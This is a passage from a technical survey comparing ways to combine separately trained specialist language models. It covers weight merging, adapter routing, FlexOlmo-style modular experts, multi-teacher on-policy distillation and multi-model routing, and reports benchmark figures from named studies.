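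The derivation gives b = 0, which means that five specialists remove 80% of the one-specialist tail and nine remove 89%. Five specialists should therefore achieve 90% of the improvement between one specialist and nine, and six should achieve 94%. In the experiments, the typical merge passed 85% with five specialists and 90% with six, so merges improved nearly as fast as predicted.

Model size mattered more than the number of specialists. At 32 billion parameters, averaging nine specialists gave a loss of 0.430, compared with 0.493 for a single specialist. Merging nine specialists with 0.5 billion parameters each gave 0.739. Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge because both the floor and the tail shrink with size. In their fits for plain averaging, however, the tail shrinks clearly only for code. In most other domains γ is almost zero, so a larger model helps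 mainly by lowering the floor.

The choice of method made little difference. At 32 billion parameters, TIES had a 1.7% lower loss than averaging when two specialists were merged and a 2.3% lower loss when nine were. Task arithmetic was slightly better than averaging with two specialists and slightly worse with nine. The researchers set λ to 0.8/k, so their version of task arithmetic was the same as averaging, except that it reduced the average change to the weights by a fifth.

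The formula also fitted merges of Llama and Gemma models. A smaller test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters extended the pool to 16 specialists, including new ones for Japanese, Korean, medicine and Java. The average loss fell from 0.777 with two specialists to 0.644 with 16. Wang, Gu and colleagues regard this as the same law, but the improvement came more slowly than 1/k predicts. Going from two specialists to six gave 54% of the total drop between two and 16, while a pure 1/k tail would give 76%. Matching these losses requires a b of about 5 instead of near zero. One possible reason is that a more varied pool contains specialists too far apart for the approximation behind 1/k to hold.

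### What happens to each specialist's own task

The scaling law averages over random groups of specialists, including groups with no specialist for the domain under test. A larger group is more likely to include that specialist, so the average loss can fall as the group size k grows even while each specialist's skill declines.

A set of ordinary tests on Llama 3.1 8B makes the difference visible. Wang, Gu and colleagues merged five specialists in every combination with task arithmetic. These are the scores on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems:

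| Specialists merged | Average over all groups | Average over groups that include the mathematics specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

A developer who merges specialists at random gains from each one added, but merging the mathematics specialist with the other four lowers its mathematics score by almost 20 points. The five-way merge also scored lower than the best specialist on following instructions (25.1 against 54.5) and on HumanEval+, a programming test (42.1 against 54.3), and it refused fewer harmful requests than the safety specialist. Scores fell much less on tests that no single specialist dominated, such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (52.8 against 54.0).

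Merged models lose skill because averaging k task vectors gives each one a weight of 1/k, so each specialist contributes less of its own change as tasks are added. A developer can instead keep the scaling factor λ fixed, but then each new specialist moves the weights further from the base model and makes conflicts larger.

Merging harms related tasks less because their weight changes are partly similar. When 32-billion-parameter models were merged with DARE, adding a science specialist lowered the loss on science domains by 0.073 on average. Adding a mathematics specialist lowered the loss on mathematics by 0.012 but raised it on science by 0.013. Positive transfer and interference therefore also occur when specialists are trained separately and then merged.

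Wang, Gu and colleagues also compared merging with fine-tuning a monolithic model on all nine domains. They report that the merged model's loss approached the monolithic model's and that merging took negligible computing time, but they plot the comparison without listing the losses. Merging nine 72-billion-parameter specialists took less than 50 minutes of chip time, excluding the time spent training them, so merging takes little computing only for a developer who already has the specialists. The comparison also uses loss, which keeps falling after test scores have levelled off. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 37.5% with one specialist to 38.8% with three and then stopped improving.

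### Ensembling, merging and routing with adapters

If averaging weakens the specialists, a developer can instead combine their predictions or change the blend for each input. Lotfi and colleagues compared these options on one set of adapters for Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each adapter is a low-rank change to the weights, which means the change to a large matrix is stored as the product of two thin ones. A rank-4 change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix therefore needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

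Lotfi and colleagues used ten adapters from earlier work by Ostapenko and colleagues, who had first trained one adapter for each of 256 language tasks. Ostapenko and colleagues had then grouped similar tasks and trained a new adapter for each of the ten groups. Lotfi and colleagues measured the average loss on all 256 tasks without giving the system the identity of the task.

| Method, from lowest loss to highest | Passes through the model per token | What the system stores |
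|---|---|---|
| Trained routing | 1 | Ten adapters and a router |
| Ensembling with learned weights | 10 | Ten adapters |
| Ensembling with equal weights | 10 | Ten adapters |
| Merging with learned weights | 1 | One adapter |
| Merging with equal weights | 1 | One adapter |

Ensembling averages the ten models' probabilities for the next token. Routing, in this experiment, merges the adapters differently for each input. The router picks the proportions, adds up the adapters in those proportions, and runs the model once. Routing came close to an ideal system that was always given the task's correct group, so a developer with enough storage has little reason to run an ensemble. A single adapter distilled from the ensemble did slightly better than equal-weight ensembling, also with one pass.

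The number of passes doesn't measure everything trained routing requires. The router may have more parameters than the adapters, and the researchers trained it on data from all 256 tasks. Adding an adapter would mean retraining the router with data from every task. Arrow, an existing method that computes the router from the adapters' weights without training, had a higher loss and depended heavily on using several adapters at once. Going from four adapters to one raised its loss by 0.303, compared with 0.013 for the trained router.

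A single rank-4 adapter trained on all 256 tasks did badly here. Equal-weight merging had a higher loss than all the ensembles and most of the baselines, but not higher than this shared adapter, which is the same size. This is only weak evidence for training separately and merging afterwards, because a rank-4 adapter has very little capacity for 256 tasks, and a developer who trains on everything would normally use a larger adapter or train the whole network.

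The ten group adapters had a lower loss than the 256 single-task adapters in equal-weight ensembling and merging, and even when the researchers picked the right adapter for every task. For 58 of the 256 tasks, the single-task adapter trained on that task wasn't the best at it. Training on related tasks together evidently helped, so a developer adding many small tasks may do better with fewer specialists, each trained on several related tasks.

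### From Branch-Train-Merge to FlexOlmo

Full-size specialists raise the same choices but require much more resources. Branch-Train-Merge (Li et al., 2022) copies one base model and trains each copy on a different domain. It can then average the copies' weights or combine their predictions, giving more influence to the copies that best predict the current text.

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX; Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) builds an MoE from the copies. It turns each copy's feed-forward layers into an expert and averages the attention layers. It then trains the whole network, including the new router, on all the domains together. This joint training repairs the mismatch between the parts, but it needs all the data in one place, and afterwards every part may have learned from every domain.

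Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, designed a system that doesn't need joint training. They had in mind hospitals, publishers and other organisations that might contribute to a model but can't hand over their data. FlexOlmo works in five steps:

1. A developer trains a public model, here with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of web text, and gives a copy to each data owner.
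2. Each owner builds a two-expert MoE, in which both experts start as copies of the public model's feed-forward layers. The owner freezes one of them and all the attention layers, and trains the other on private data, here 50 billion tokens.
3. The owner also trains the list of router weights that decides when to use the new expert. This list starts as an average of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes to summarize the topics of sample documents.
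4. The developer collects the trained experts and stacks their router lists into one router. Each owner has compared its expert only with the public one, so the developer subtracts a little from every private expert's score to stop the new experts from competing too strongly.
5. To remove a data source, the developer deletes its expert and its router list.

Each owner's expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert and the same attention layers, which makes it compatible with experts its owner has never seen. In a test with four data sets, experts trained this way averaged 46.7 over 24 tasks. Training them without the frozen public expert lowered the average to 38.8.

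In an optional last step, each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer uses them to tune the combined router. This step raised the average on the same tasks from 46.7 to 47.8.

### FlexOlmo against merging and joint training

The full FlexOlmo system has eight experts, one public and seven for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It stores 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion on each token. Across 31 tasks, it averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the prediction-averaging version of Branch-Train-Merge. Nearly half of its lead over Branch-Train-Merge came from mathematics, where FlexOlmo scored 48.5 and Branch-Train-Merge scored 23.1. Branch-Train-Merge was better at code, 24.0 to 17.2.

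FlexOlmo kept much more of its specialists' skill than the five-way Llama merge did. FlexOlmo's mathematics expert, tested as a standalone model, scored 53.1 in mathematics but 41.8 overall. On poems, FlexOlmo scored 62.2, below the creative-writing specialist's 67.5. On news, it scored 80.7, above the news specialist's 77.7.

The comparison with joint training uses four of the data sets and 24 tasks:

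| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Equal-weight averaging | 39.6 |
| BTX, with joint training on public data only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same training compute | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same training data | 51.5 |

Training the joint MoE on the same data took about twice as much compute, so the equal-compute version trained on only half the data. Shi and colleagues correctly report that FlexOlmo beat a jointly trained MoE at equal compute, but the 1.5-point lead is less certain because this round of tests used only 100 questions per subtask. A developer who is short of data but not of compute would still do better with joint training, by 3.7 points. The BTX result is weak evidence about the original method, which would have trained on all the data.

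Another experiment started from a stronger model, a checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers added a mathematics expert and a code expert, then compared the resulting FlexOlmo model with the released OLMo 2 7B, a dense model trained further from the same checkpoint with the same compute. FlexOlmo averaged 52.8 and the dense model 49.8, but FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation per token at inference.

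### Removing a data source

When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, FlexOlmo became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. Deletion is unusually complete in this design because no other owner's expert trained on the news data and the attention layers stayed frozen. The optional router tuning makes deletion slightly less complete, because the private data influence which public documents the developer uses to adjust the router lists of all the experts. A developer who needs a strict guarantee can skip the tuning, but the model then scores 1.1 points lower on the 31 tasks.

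An expert can leak some of its training text while it is in the system. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for the mathematics specialist alone, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on those documents and presumably guessed some predictable passages. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one document can affect the weights.

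### Smaller experts and later training stages

Each full-size expert adds over 4 billion parameters to FlexOlmo, so storage becomes a problem as domains are added. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reduced storage by compressing the finished experts. It subtracted the public expert's weights from each private expert's to get a task vector, then kept only a low-rank approximation of that vector. The system with six compressed experts and the public one averaged 47.18 over 120 tasks and stored 10.75 billion parameters. The same design with full-size experts averaged 45.46 and stored 33.27 billion.

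So most of the added weights were unnecessary. The improvement in score is less certain, because Pirchert and colleagues chose each expert's rank by its results on the same tests, which favours the compressed version. Experts needed higher ranks for tests of reasoning than for tests of knowledge, and the mathematics expert got worse when compressed. A developer with many knowledge-heavy domains can therefore save more storage by compressing experts than one adding new kinds of reasoning.

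Morrison and colleagues, whose joined system builds on FlexOlmo, found that freezing the attention layers hurts later training stages, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have to change more than the feed-forward layers. Their tool-use specialist had to learn new tokens that mark calls to a tool. With all the shared layers frozen, it scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as with no training. Unfreezing the layers that read and write tokens raised the score to 46.4. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, freezing the shared layers stopped the reward from rising at all. Their system therefore averages its shared layers instead of keeping them frozen throughout, and so loses FlexOlmo's ability to delete a specialist cleanly.

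The routed experts still interfered with each other much less than merged ones. The system scored 57.9 on mathematics with only the mathematics expert added to the starting model, and 56.2 after Morrison and colleagues added experts for code, tool use and safety. When they replaced the code expert with a newer one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, while the scores in the other six categories changed by less than 2 points.

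Morrison and colleagues built a BTX model from five fully separate dense models and a trained router. It averaged 46.7, compared with 49.1 for their own system. BTX scored higher in mathematics (62.1 to 56.2) but much lower in code (32.1 to 49.9). Their explanation is that fully separate specialists can each become stronger but combine less well.

Separately trained specialists still need general data. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics specialist on mathematics alone, its overall score fell to 25.8, from 31.3 for the model it started from. Mixing in general examples raised the score to 36.8. Each team therefore has to repeat some general training that a monolithic model goes through only once.

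None of these routed systems has more than eight full-size experts, and none is as sparse as the large jointly trained MoEs. FlexOlmo's MMLU score stopped improving beyond four active experts out of eight. Morrison and colleagues' system needed four active experts to come close to its score with all five.

### Removable experts without separate training

Joint training may provide some of the benefits of separate experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) argue in *EMO* that FlexOlmo and BTX limit a model by fixing its domains in advance, and that many documents have no obvious domain. They trained one MoE with 14 billion total and 1 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects come to share pools without anyone labelling them.

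To keep load balancing from working against these pools, the researchers balanced the load over many more documents than usual, so that different documents could use different experts. They also varied the pool size during training, which lets a user keep a group of experts of any size.

To make a small mathematics model, for instance, a user runs a few mathematics questions through the router and keeps the experts that the router ranks highest. EMO's scores on tests of particular subjects fell by about 1 percentage point with a quarter of the experts and about 3 points with an eighth. The scores of a standard MoE with the same design and training data fell by 10 and 15 points. When the whole model ran, making the experts separable lowered performance only slightly. EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard MoE on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 points higher on the other.

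A developer who wants a smaller model for one subject can therefore get it without training specialists separately. EMO doesn't replace FlexOlmo for a hospital that may later withdraw its records. Training EMO requires all the documents in one place, and any expert, as well as the shared attention layers, may have learned from the hospital's records.

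## Experiments that distil separately trained specialists into one model

Weight merging weakens the specialists, and routing makes the system larger with each specialist added. Distillation is a third option, but it requires another round of training, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). With a specialist teacher for each domain, the student can learn from all of them without growing.

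### How a student learns from its own answers

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. The student gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, because the teacher's answers don't contain them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers. With several teachers, the method has five steps:

1. The developer starts from one shared checkpoint and trains a specialist for each domain, usually with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.
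2. The student, which has the same vocabulary as the specialists, answers a prompt from one domain, such as mathematics.
3. The mathematics specialist reads the student's answer. At each token, it computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's at all of those positions.
5. The student does the same with prompts from the other domains, and each prompt goes to the specialist for its domain.

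The training loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the specialist gives it q(v), the loss at one position is

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

Suppose the problem is 3x + 5 = 20 and the student has generated "3x =". For the next token, it gives "25" a probability of 0.6 and "15" a probability of 0.4, while the specialist gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The loss is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.14.

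If the student does write "25", the specialist also scores the rest of the answer with the mistake in place. It might give a high probability to "wait", which would train the student to flag the error. Distillation therefore provides much more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning, which would give the whole answer a single score.

The divergence is "reverse" because the student's probabilities come first. This order heavily penalizes the student for producing tokens to which the specialist gives low probability, but only lightly for leaving out one of several good options. If the specialist is split evenly between two solution methods and the student always uses the first, the reverse divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The forward divergence, which puts the specialist's probabilities first, would be infinite.

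### DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and KAT-Coder

DeepSeek-AI trained its earlier model, V3.2, with a stage of reinforcement learning that mixed several domains. For V4 it replaced that stage entirely with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. It trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction following. It also trained different specialists for the model's three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own limits on the length of an answer. More than ten teachers then trained a single student, which minimized a weighted sum of the divergences from them:

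L(θ) = Σ w_i D_KL(π_θ‖π_i)

Here π_θ is the student, π_i is specialist i, and w_i is the importance that the developers gave to that specialist.

Many systems save computation by comparing only the probabilities of the token that the student wrote. In the algebra example, this gives an estimate of 2.48 if the student wrote "25" and −0.87 if it wrote "15". The estimates average out to the correct 1.14, but each one is far off. DeepSeek-AI reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so its system compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much memory, so the system saves each teacher's final internal state and recomputes them as needed.

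DeepSeek-AI states that distillation avoids the losses that often come with weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning. But its description of the new stage gives no scores for a V4 model trained the old way, and the report has no ablation section (experiments that change one component at a time). Comparing V4 with V3.2 doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either, because DeepSeek-AI also changed the architecture and the pretraining.

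Moonshot AI made a similar switch between K2 and K3. *Kimi K2* describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning, while for K3 the company describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, there were three levels of effort in each domain. Moonshot AI distilled the resulting nine specialists into one model.

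The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for a coding model, with specialists in software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. The model's developers chose distillation to reduce the "see-saw effect", in which combining specialists improves one skill but worsens another.

These choices show that developers find the method practical at very large scale. Researchers have to run both this method and joint training from the same starting point to learn whether it produces a better model.

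### A direct comparison with joint reinforcement learning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes that comparison on a small model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples and then applied reinforcement learning in five domains. One copy trained on all five together for 1,000 steps. Five other copies each trained on one domain for 400 steps, and the researchers combined these specialists by weight merging or distillation. The table shows the average benchmark score for each domain, and the last column shows the average across all nine benchmarks.

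| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions | Tool use | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.7 | 54.0 | 24.2 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Five specialists, each on its own domain | 74.0 | 61.9 | 30.0 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| Joint training | 77.3 | 59.9 | 30.4 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Specialists distilled into one model | 77.5 | 61.1 | 31.2 | 76.5 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
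| Specialists merged with TIES | 77.9 | 59.3 | 32.8 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 61.0 |
| Specialists merged by plain averaging | 66.0 | 58.3 | 28.1 | 62.8 | 53.2 | 53.7 |

Joint training, distillation and TIES finished within 0.6 points of each other. Their order means little, because each result comes from a single training run and on some benchmarks each model answered every question only once. All three scored higher on average than the specialists did on their own domains, and coding was the only domain where all three scored lower than the specialist. With five domains and 4 billion parameters, positive transfer was therefore larger than interference for all three methods.

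The transfer sometimes required data from both domains. Training on mathematics, coding, science or instruction following alone did not improve tool use, because the training answers in those domains contain no tool calls. Yet the joint model used tools better than the tool-use specialist. Skills from the other domains evidently helped once the model also had examples of tool use.

The two approaches differed much more in compute than in scores. Training the five specialists took 15,779 GPU hours and distillation took another 1,452, or 17,230 in total. Joint training took 10,051, which is 58.3% of that total. Joint training reached the same score with half as many steps as the five specialists combined, so it trained on fewer examples from each domain.

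In a second comparison, the researchers cut each specialist's training to 200 steps, so that the five together took as many steps as the joint run. The joint model then led by 4.15 points, 61.18 to 57.03. The comparison did not equalize GPU hours, however. At the longer runs' average GPU hours per step, the five short runs would take about 7,900 GPU hours, or 9,300 if the specialists were combined by distillation. The joint run used somewhat more compute, but probably not enough to explain the whole lead.

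Joint training did worse on one measure, in which each model judged whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. The model scored 83.3 before reinforcement learning, and the distilled and merged models stayed close to that, at 81.0 and 82.3. The joint model fell to 58.1. Its weakest area was instruction following, where it scored 27.5.

The researchers take this as a sign of interference that ordinary scores don't reveal. That may be right, but they used only one prompt and counted any reply without a readable verdict as a negative judgement, so a model that had merely stopped following the required format would also have scored badly. When the models judged only their final answers, the joint model scored 73.9, slightly above the 71.8 from before reinforcement learning but below the distilled model's 78.9.

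*To Mix or To Merge* recommends joint training when compute is limited. It recommends separate training when a developer already has the specialists, needs the highest score in a single domain, or cares about a model's ability to check itself.

### Specialists that are harder to combine

The specialists in that experiment were trained from a common starting model with only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Specialists often receive far more training. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied six specialists that had each undergone large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. All six started from an internal model at the Chinese company Kuaishou, based on a 35-billion-parameter MoE. They covered instruction following, visual perception, general reasoning, reasoning in a specialized domain, and two kinds of business task.

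The researchers measured success by recovery, the share of the specialists' average improvement that the combined model keeps:

recovery = (combined model − starting model) / (specialists − starting model)

| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Weight averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES, the best weight merge | 71.61 | 42.3% |
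| IM-MOPD, the best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full recipe of Liang and colleagues | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Six specialists, each on its own domain | 73.67 | 100% |

Their recipe makes four changes to plain distillation:

- The student starts from an average of the starting model and all six specialists.
- It trains on prompts that a specialist solves but the starting model doesn't, and later returns to those it still gets wrong.
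- Every domain counts equally in the loss. Answers in general reasoning averaged 5,500 tokens and those in perception 1,100, so with equal numbers of prompts, averaging over tokens would give general reasoning about 30% of the weight and perception 6%.
- A frozen copy of the merged model acts as an extra teacher, on prompts that the starting model could already solve. This keeps the student from drifting away from skills it already has.

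With these four changes, recovery was 91.3%. It fell by 19.9 percentage points without the merged start, 13.9 points with random prompts, 30.6 points with averaging over all tokens, and 30.5 points without the extra teacher.

A short final stage raised recovery to 97.0%. After the main stage, the student lagged mostly in general reasoning, so the researchers averaged its weights with those of the general-reasoning specialist. This moved the student away from the domain-reasoning specialist, so they then distilled both specialists into it for another ten updates. The final student scored at least 98.9% as high as each specialist in that specialist's domain, and higher than the perception specialist. The main stage took 550 GPU hours and the final stage 35, excluding the specialists' training.

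Recovery percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists improved by only 3.57 points on average, so the gap between 30.0% and 97.0% recovery is 2.4 points on the tests. Four of the six capabilities were also tested only on internal benchmarks, which nobody outside the company can check.

The researchers repeated the experiment with public models and data, using five 4-billion-parameter specialists in medicine, law, finance, tool use and instruction following. The specialists raised the average score from 44.1 to 71.0. Weight averaging reached 51.1, plain distillation 63.2, IM-MOPD 69.5 and the full recipe 70.4. The full recipe again came close to the specialists, but it beat IM-MOPD, the best earlier method, by only 0.9 points.

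Neither experiment includes a model trained jointly on all the domains, so they provide no evidence that training the specialists separately was better than training one model from the start. They do provide good evidence on how to combine existing specialists.

### Merging as a starting point

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the student's starting weights. They used five specialists built on a 30-billion-parameter vision-language MoE, one each for science problems, image questions, documents, graphical interfaces, and the spatial tasks a robot faces. They merged the specialists with DARE, giving each equal weight, then distilled the specialists into the merged model. The scores are averages over 19 benchmarks across the five domains.

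| Student's starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| One model fine-tuned on data from several domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Document specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge of all five specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |

Using the best specialist in each domain would give an average score of 70.9. Merging the specialists closed 74% of the gap between the base model's score and 70.9, and merging followed by 50 distillation updates closed 92%. A student that started from the base model needed 200 updates to reach 67.7, about what the merged model scored without distillation.

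Part of the merge's success comes from the breadth of the specialists. The document specialist alone closed about 80% of the same gap, more than the merge did. Both it and the specialist for graphical interfaces had started from a model already fine-tuned on several domains, so these results don't come from purely separate training. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four specialists that had each trained only on their own domain. After 100 updates, starting from the merge still beat starting from the best specialist by 1.4 points.

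Distillation helped most where the merge had lost the most. On a test of mathematical problems with images, the merged model scored 12.6 points below the specialist, and distillation recovered 7.6 of those points. In the spatial domain, the student scored 57.1, higher than the specialist that taught it, because the merge had also added relevant skills from the document and image specialists.

The other choices in the method mattered less. None of the several ways the researchers tried to improve the merging weights did noticeably better than equal weights after distillation. Training on the student's own answers raised the score by 1.2 points compared with training on the teachers' answers. In a separate test, the gain was 0.5 points when the loss covered only the tokens the student wrote, and 1.7 to 2.0 points when it also covered other likely tokens. This supports DeepSeek-AI's decision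 to use the whole vocabulary, though comparing only the 16 most likely tokens worked about as well.

Unlike every specialist, the one jointly trained model in the table had no reinforcement learning, so its lower score doesn't count against joint training in general.

Some of the gain from distillation may be available without any further training. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, choose the weights of each linear layer so that its output comes as close as possible to every specialist's output, on the inputs that the specialist receives when it reads its own answers. If W_i is specialist i's weight matrix and C_i is the average of xxᵀ over those inputs x, the least-squares solution is

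W = (Σ W_i C_i)(Σ C_i)⁻¹

If a weight is 1.4 in the mathematics specialist and 0.8 in the code specialist, and the average squared input is 9 for mathematics and 1 for code, the formula gives (1.4 × 9 + 0.8 × 1)/10 = 1.34, while plain averaging gives 1.1. The combined weight stays close to the mathematics specialist's value, which matters more because the mathematics inputs are larger. Yang and colleagues report that the combined model was more accurate on average than either specialist. The result depended on removing answers in which the mathematics specialist had got stuck repeating itself. There were few of these, but they were long enough to make up a large share of the tokens.

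### Why the results differ

The experiments' results seem to conflict on how well weight merging works. On Liang and colleagues' recovery measure, TIES recovered 107% of the specialists' improvement in *To Mix or To Merge*, but only 42.3% for the six industrial specialists.

How well specialists merge probably depends partly on how far they have drifted from their starting model. In *To Mix or To Merge*, reinforcement learning changed about 30% of the weights in each specialist, and these changes overlapped between specialists far more than chance would predict. Where the changes overlapped, they tended to point in similar directions, which makes them easier to combine. But when Morrison and colleagues averaged specialists that had trained separately for a long time, the resulting model could barely do mathematics or write code.

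Liang and colleagues measure drift by comparing the student's 32 most likely tokens at each position with the specialist's. If 24 tokens appear on both lists, the overlap is 75%. They argue that when overlap is low, the specialist's feedback is hard for the student to use. In their industrial experiment, general reasoning had the lowest overlap and was the hardest skill to recover.

Overlap doesn't explain why plain distillation recovered only 30.0% of the gain for the industrial specialists but 71.0% for the public ones, though. Average overlap was slightly higher for the industrial specialists, at about 78% compared with 73%. The size of the specialists' improvement may matter more. The public specialists gained 27 points over a weak starting model, so the student could lose several points and still recover most of the gain. The industrial specialists gained less than 4 points, so a loss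 of only 2.5 reduced recovery to 30.0%.

Another reason for caution is that results depend on tuning. With the same six specialists, the choice of distillation recipe changed recovery by 67 percentage points. A developer who had tried only the plain version might have concluded that distillation doesn't work. Tuning advice also doesn't transfer reliably between studies. Liang and colleagues found it essential to balance the loss across domains, while Chang and colleagues averaged over all tokens and still did well. When they removed the balancing mechanisms from an earlier method, its score rose from 68.5 to 69.0. Joint training is also sensitive to its settings, as the earlier gradient surgery experiments showed, so a comparison can favour whichever method its researchers tuned more carefully.

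The results are compatible if joint training is more efficient for a developer who starts without specialists, and distillation is an effective way to use existing ones. *To Mix or To Merge* supports the claim about joint training, but only for one small model and five domains. None of these experiments compares distillation with joint training at the scale of DeepSeek-V4, or with specialists as thoroughly trained as Kuaishou's.

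Training specialists separately may also have organizational benefits for large developers, though the experiments don't measure them. Each team can choose its own data, rewards and answer lengths, and can restart a failed run without stopping the others. The specialists can train at the same time, so the work may finish sooner even if it takes more GPU hours.

### Modular in development, monolithic in use

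In distillation, the developer trains specialists separately, but the finished model is a single network with shared weights. It takes no more memory or computation to run than one specialist, and it needs no router to choose between domains.

The student in *Branch and Consolidate* was the same size as each of its six teachers and came within about 1% of each one's performance, so one network of that size had enough capacity for these six related skills. Distillation gets harder with more specialists. Liang and colleagues report extending their recipe to dozens of specialists inside the company, where training long enough for the slowest domains becomes compute-intensive.

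Distillation is also a form of joint training, since the student learns from all the domains together, so interference between domains can return. Plain distillation lowered the industrial student's score on agentic business tasks from 72.90 to 69.26.

The developer can still replace a specialist, but users see no benefit until the developer distils again. Based on the figures in *To Mix or To Merge*, retraining the tool-use specialist and repeating the distillation would take 3,723 GPU hours, compared with 10,051 for a new joint run. Separate training takes 7,180 more GPU hours for the first release, so its total would fall below that of joint training after the second such update. The coding specialist takes much longer to train, so making up the difference would take four updates to it. These figures assume that the joint model has to be retrained from the start each time. If a short round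 of extra training is enough, as it was for the mathematics skills that Ding and colleagues restored, joint training's total could stay lower for longer.

Removing a skill is harder than replacing one. Developers can delete an expert from a finished FlexOlmo model, but a distilled student has no separate part that holds what it learned from one teacher. To withdraw a data source, a developer would need to discard the specialist trained on it and distil a new student from the others, starting from weights that the discarded specialist never influenced.

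## Tests of systems built from several complete models

A developer with several specialist models can also leave them unchanged and connect them when a request comes in. There are four main ways to do this.

| Arrangement | How it works | Where it can gain | Where it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A router sends each request to one model | Different strengths, and cheap models for easy requests | Routing mistakes |
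| Averaging or voting | Every model answers, and a rule combines the answers | One model's error is outweighed by the others | Shared errors, and weak models that outvote a strong one |
| Chain | Each model continues from the previous one's notes | Each step starts with a short, clean context | Details missing from the notes, and early errors carried forward |
| Delegation | A lead model divides the job and combines the results | Parallel work in separate contexts | Repeated work and the cost of messages |

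Selecting a model for each request can save money. Suppose a large model costs 10 cents per request, a small one costs 1 cent, and the small one can handle 70% of requests. A router that recognizes those requests and sends them to the small model lowers the average cost from 10 cents to 3.7 cents. Commercial routers are designed for this kind of saving.

Any of these arrangements can use different models or copies of one model with different instructions. Copies add parallel work and fresh contexts, but no specialized weights. Experiments with copies therefore test how best to use computation at inference, and only experiments with different models provide evidence on whether to train models separately.

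### What a second model can add

Suppose two models each solve 70% of a set of problems. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the problems, so a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever either model gives one, solves 91%. If both models fail on the same problems, the selector solves only 70%.

Real selectors make mistakes. With independent errors, both models are right on 49% of the problems and exactly one is right on 42%. If the selector picks the right model in a fraction s of those 42%, the system scores

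0.49 + 0.42s

Choosing by coin toss gives 70%, the same as using one model. A selector that is right 80% of the time gives 82.6%.

Voting needs no selector, but weaker models can outvote a better one. Suppose three models with independent errors answer yes-or-no questions, one with 80% accuracy and the other two with 60%. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, would score 96.8%. A majority vote would score 74.4%, less than the best model alone. Adding a model can therefore easily lower the actual system's score, even though it can never lower a perfect selector's.

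Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

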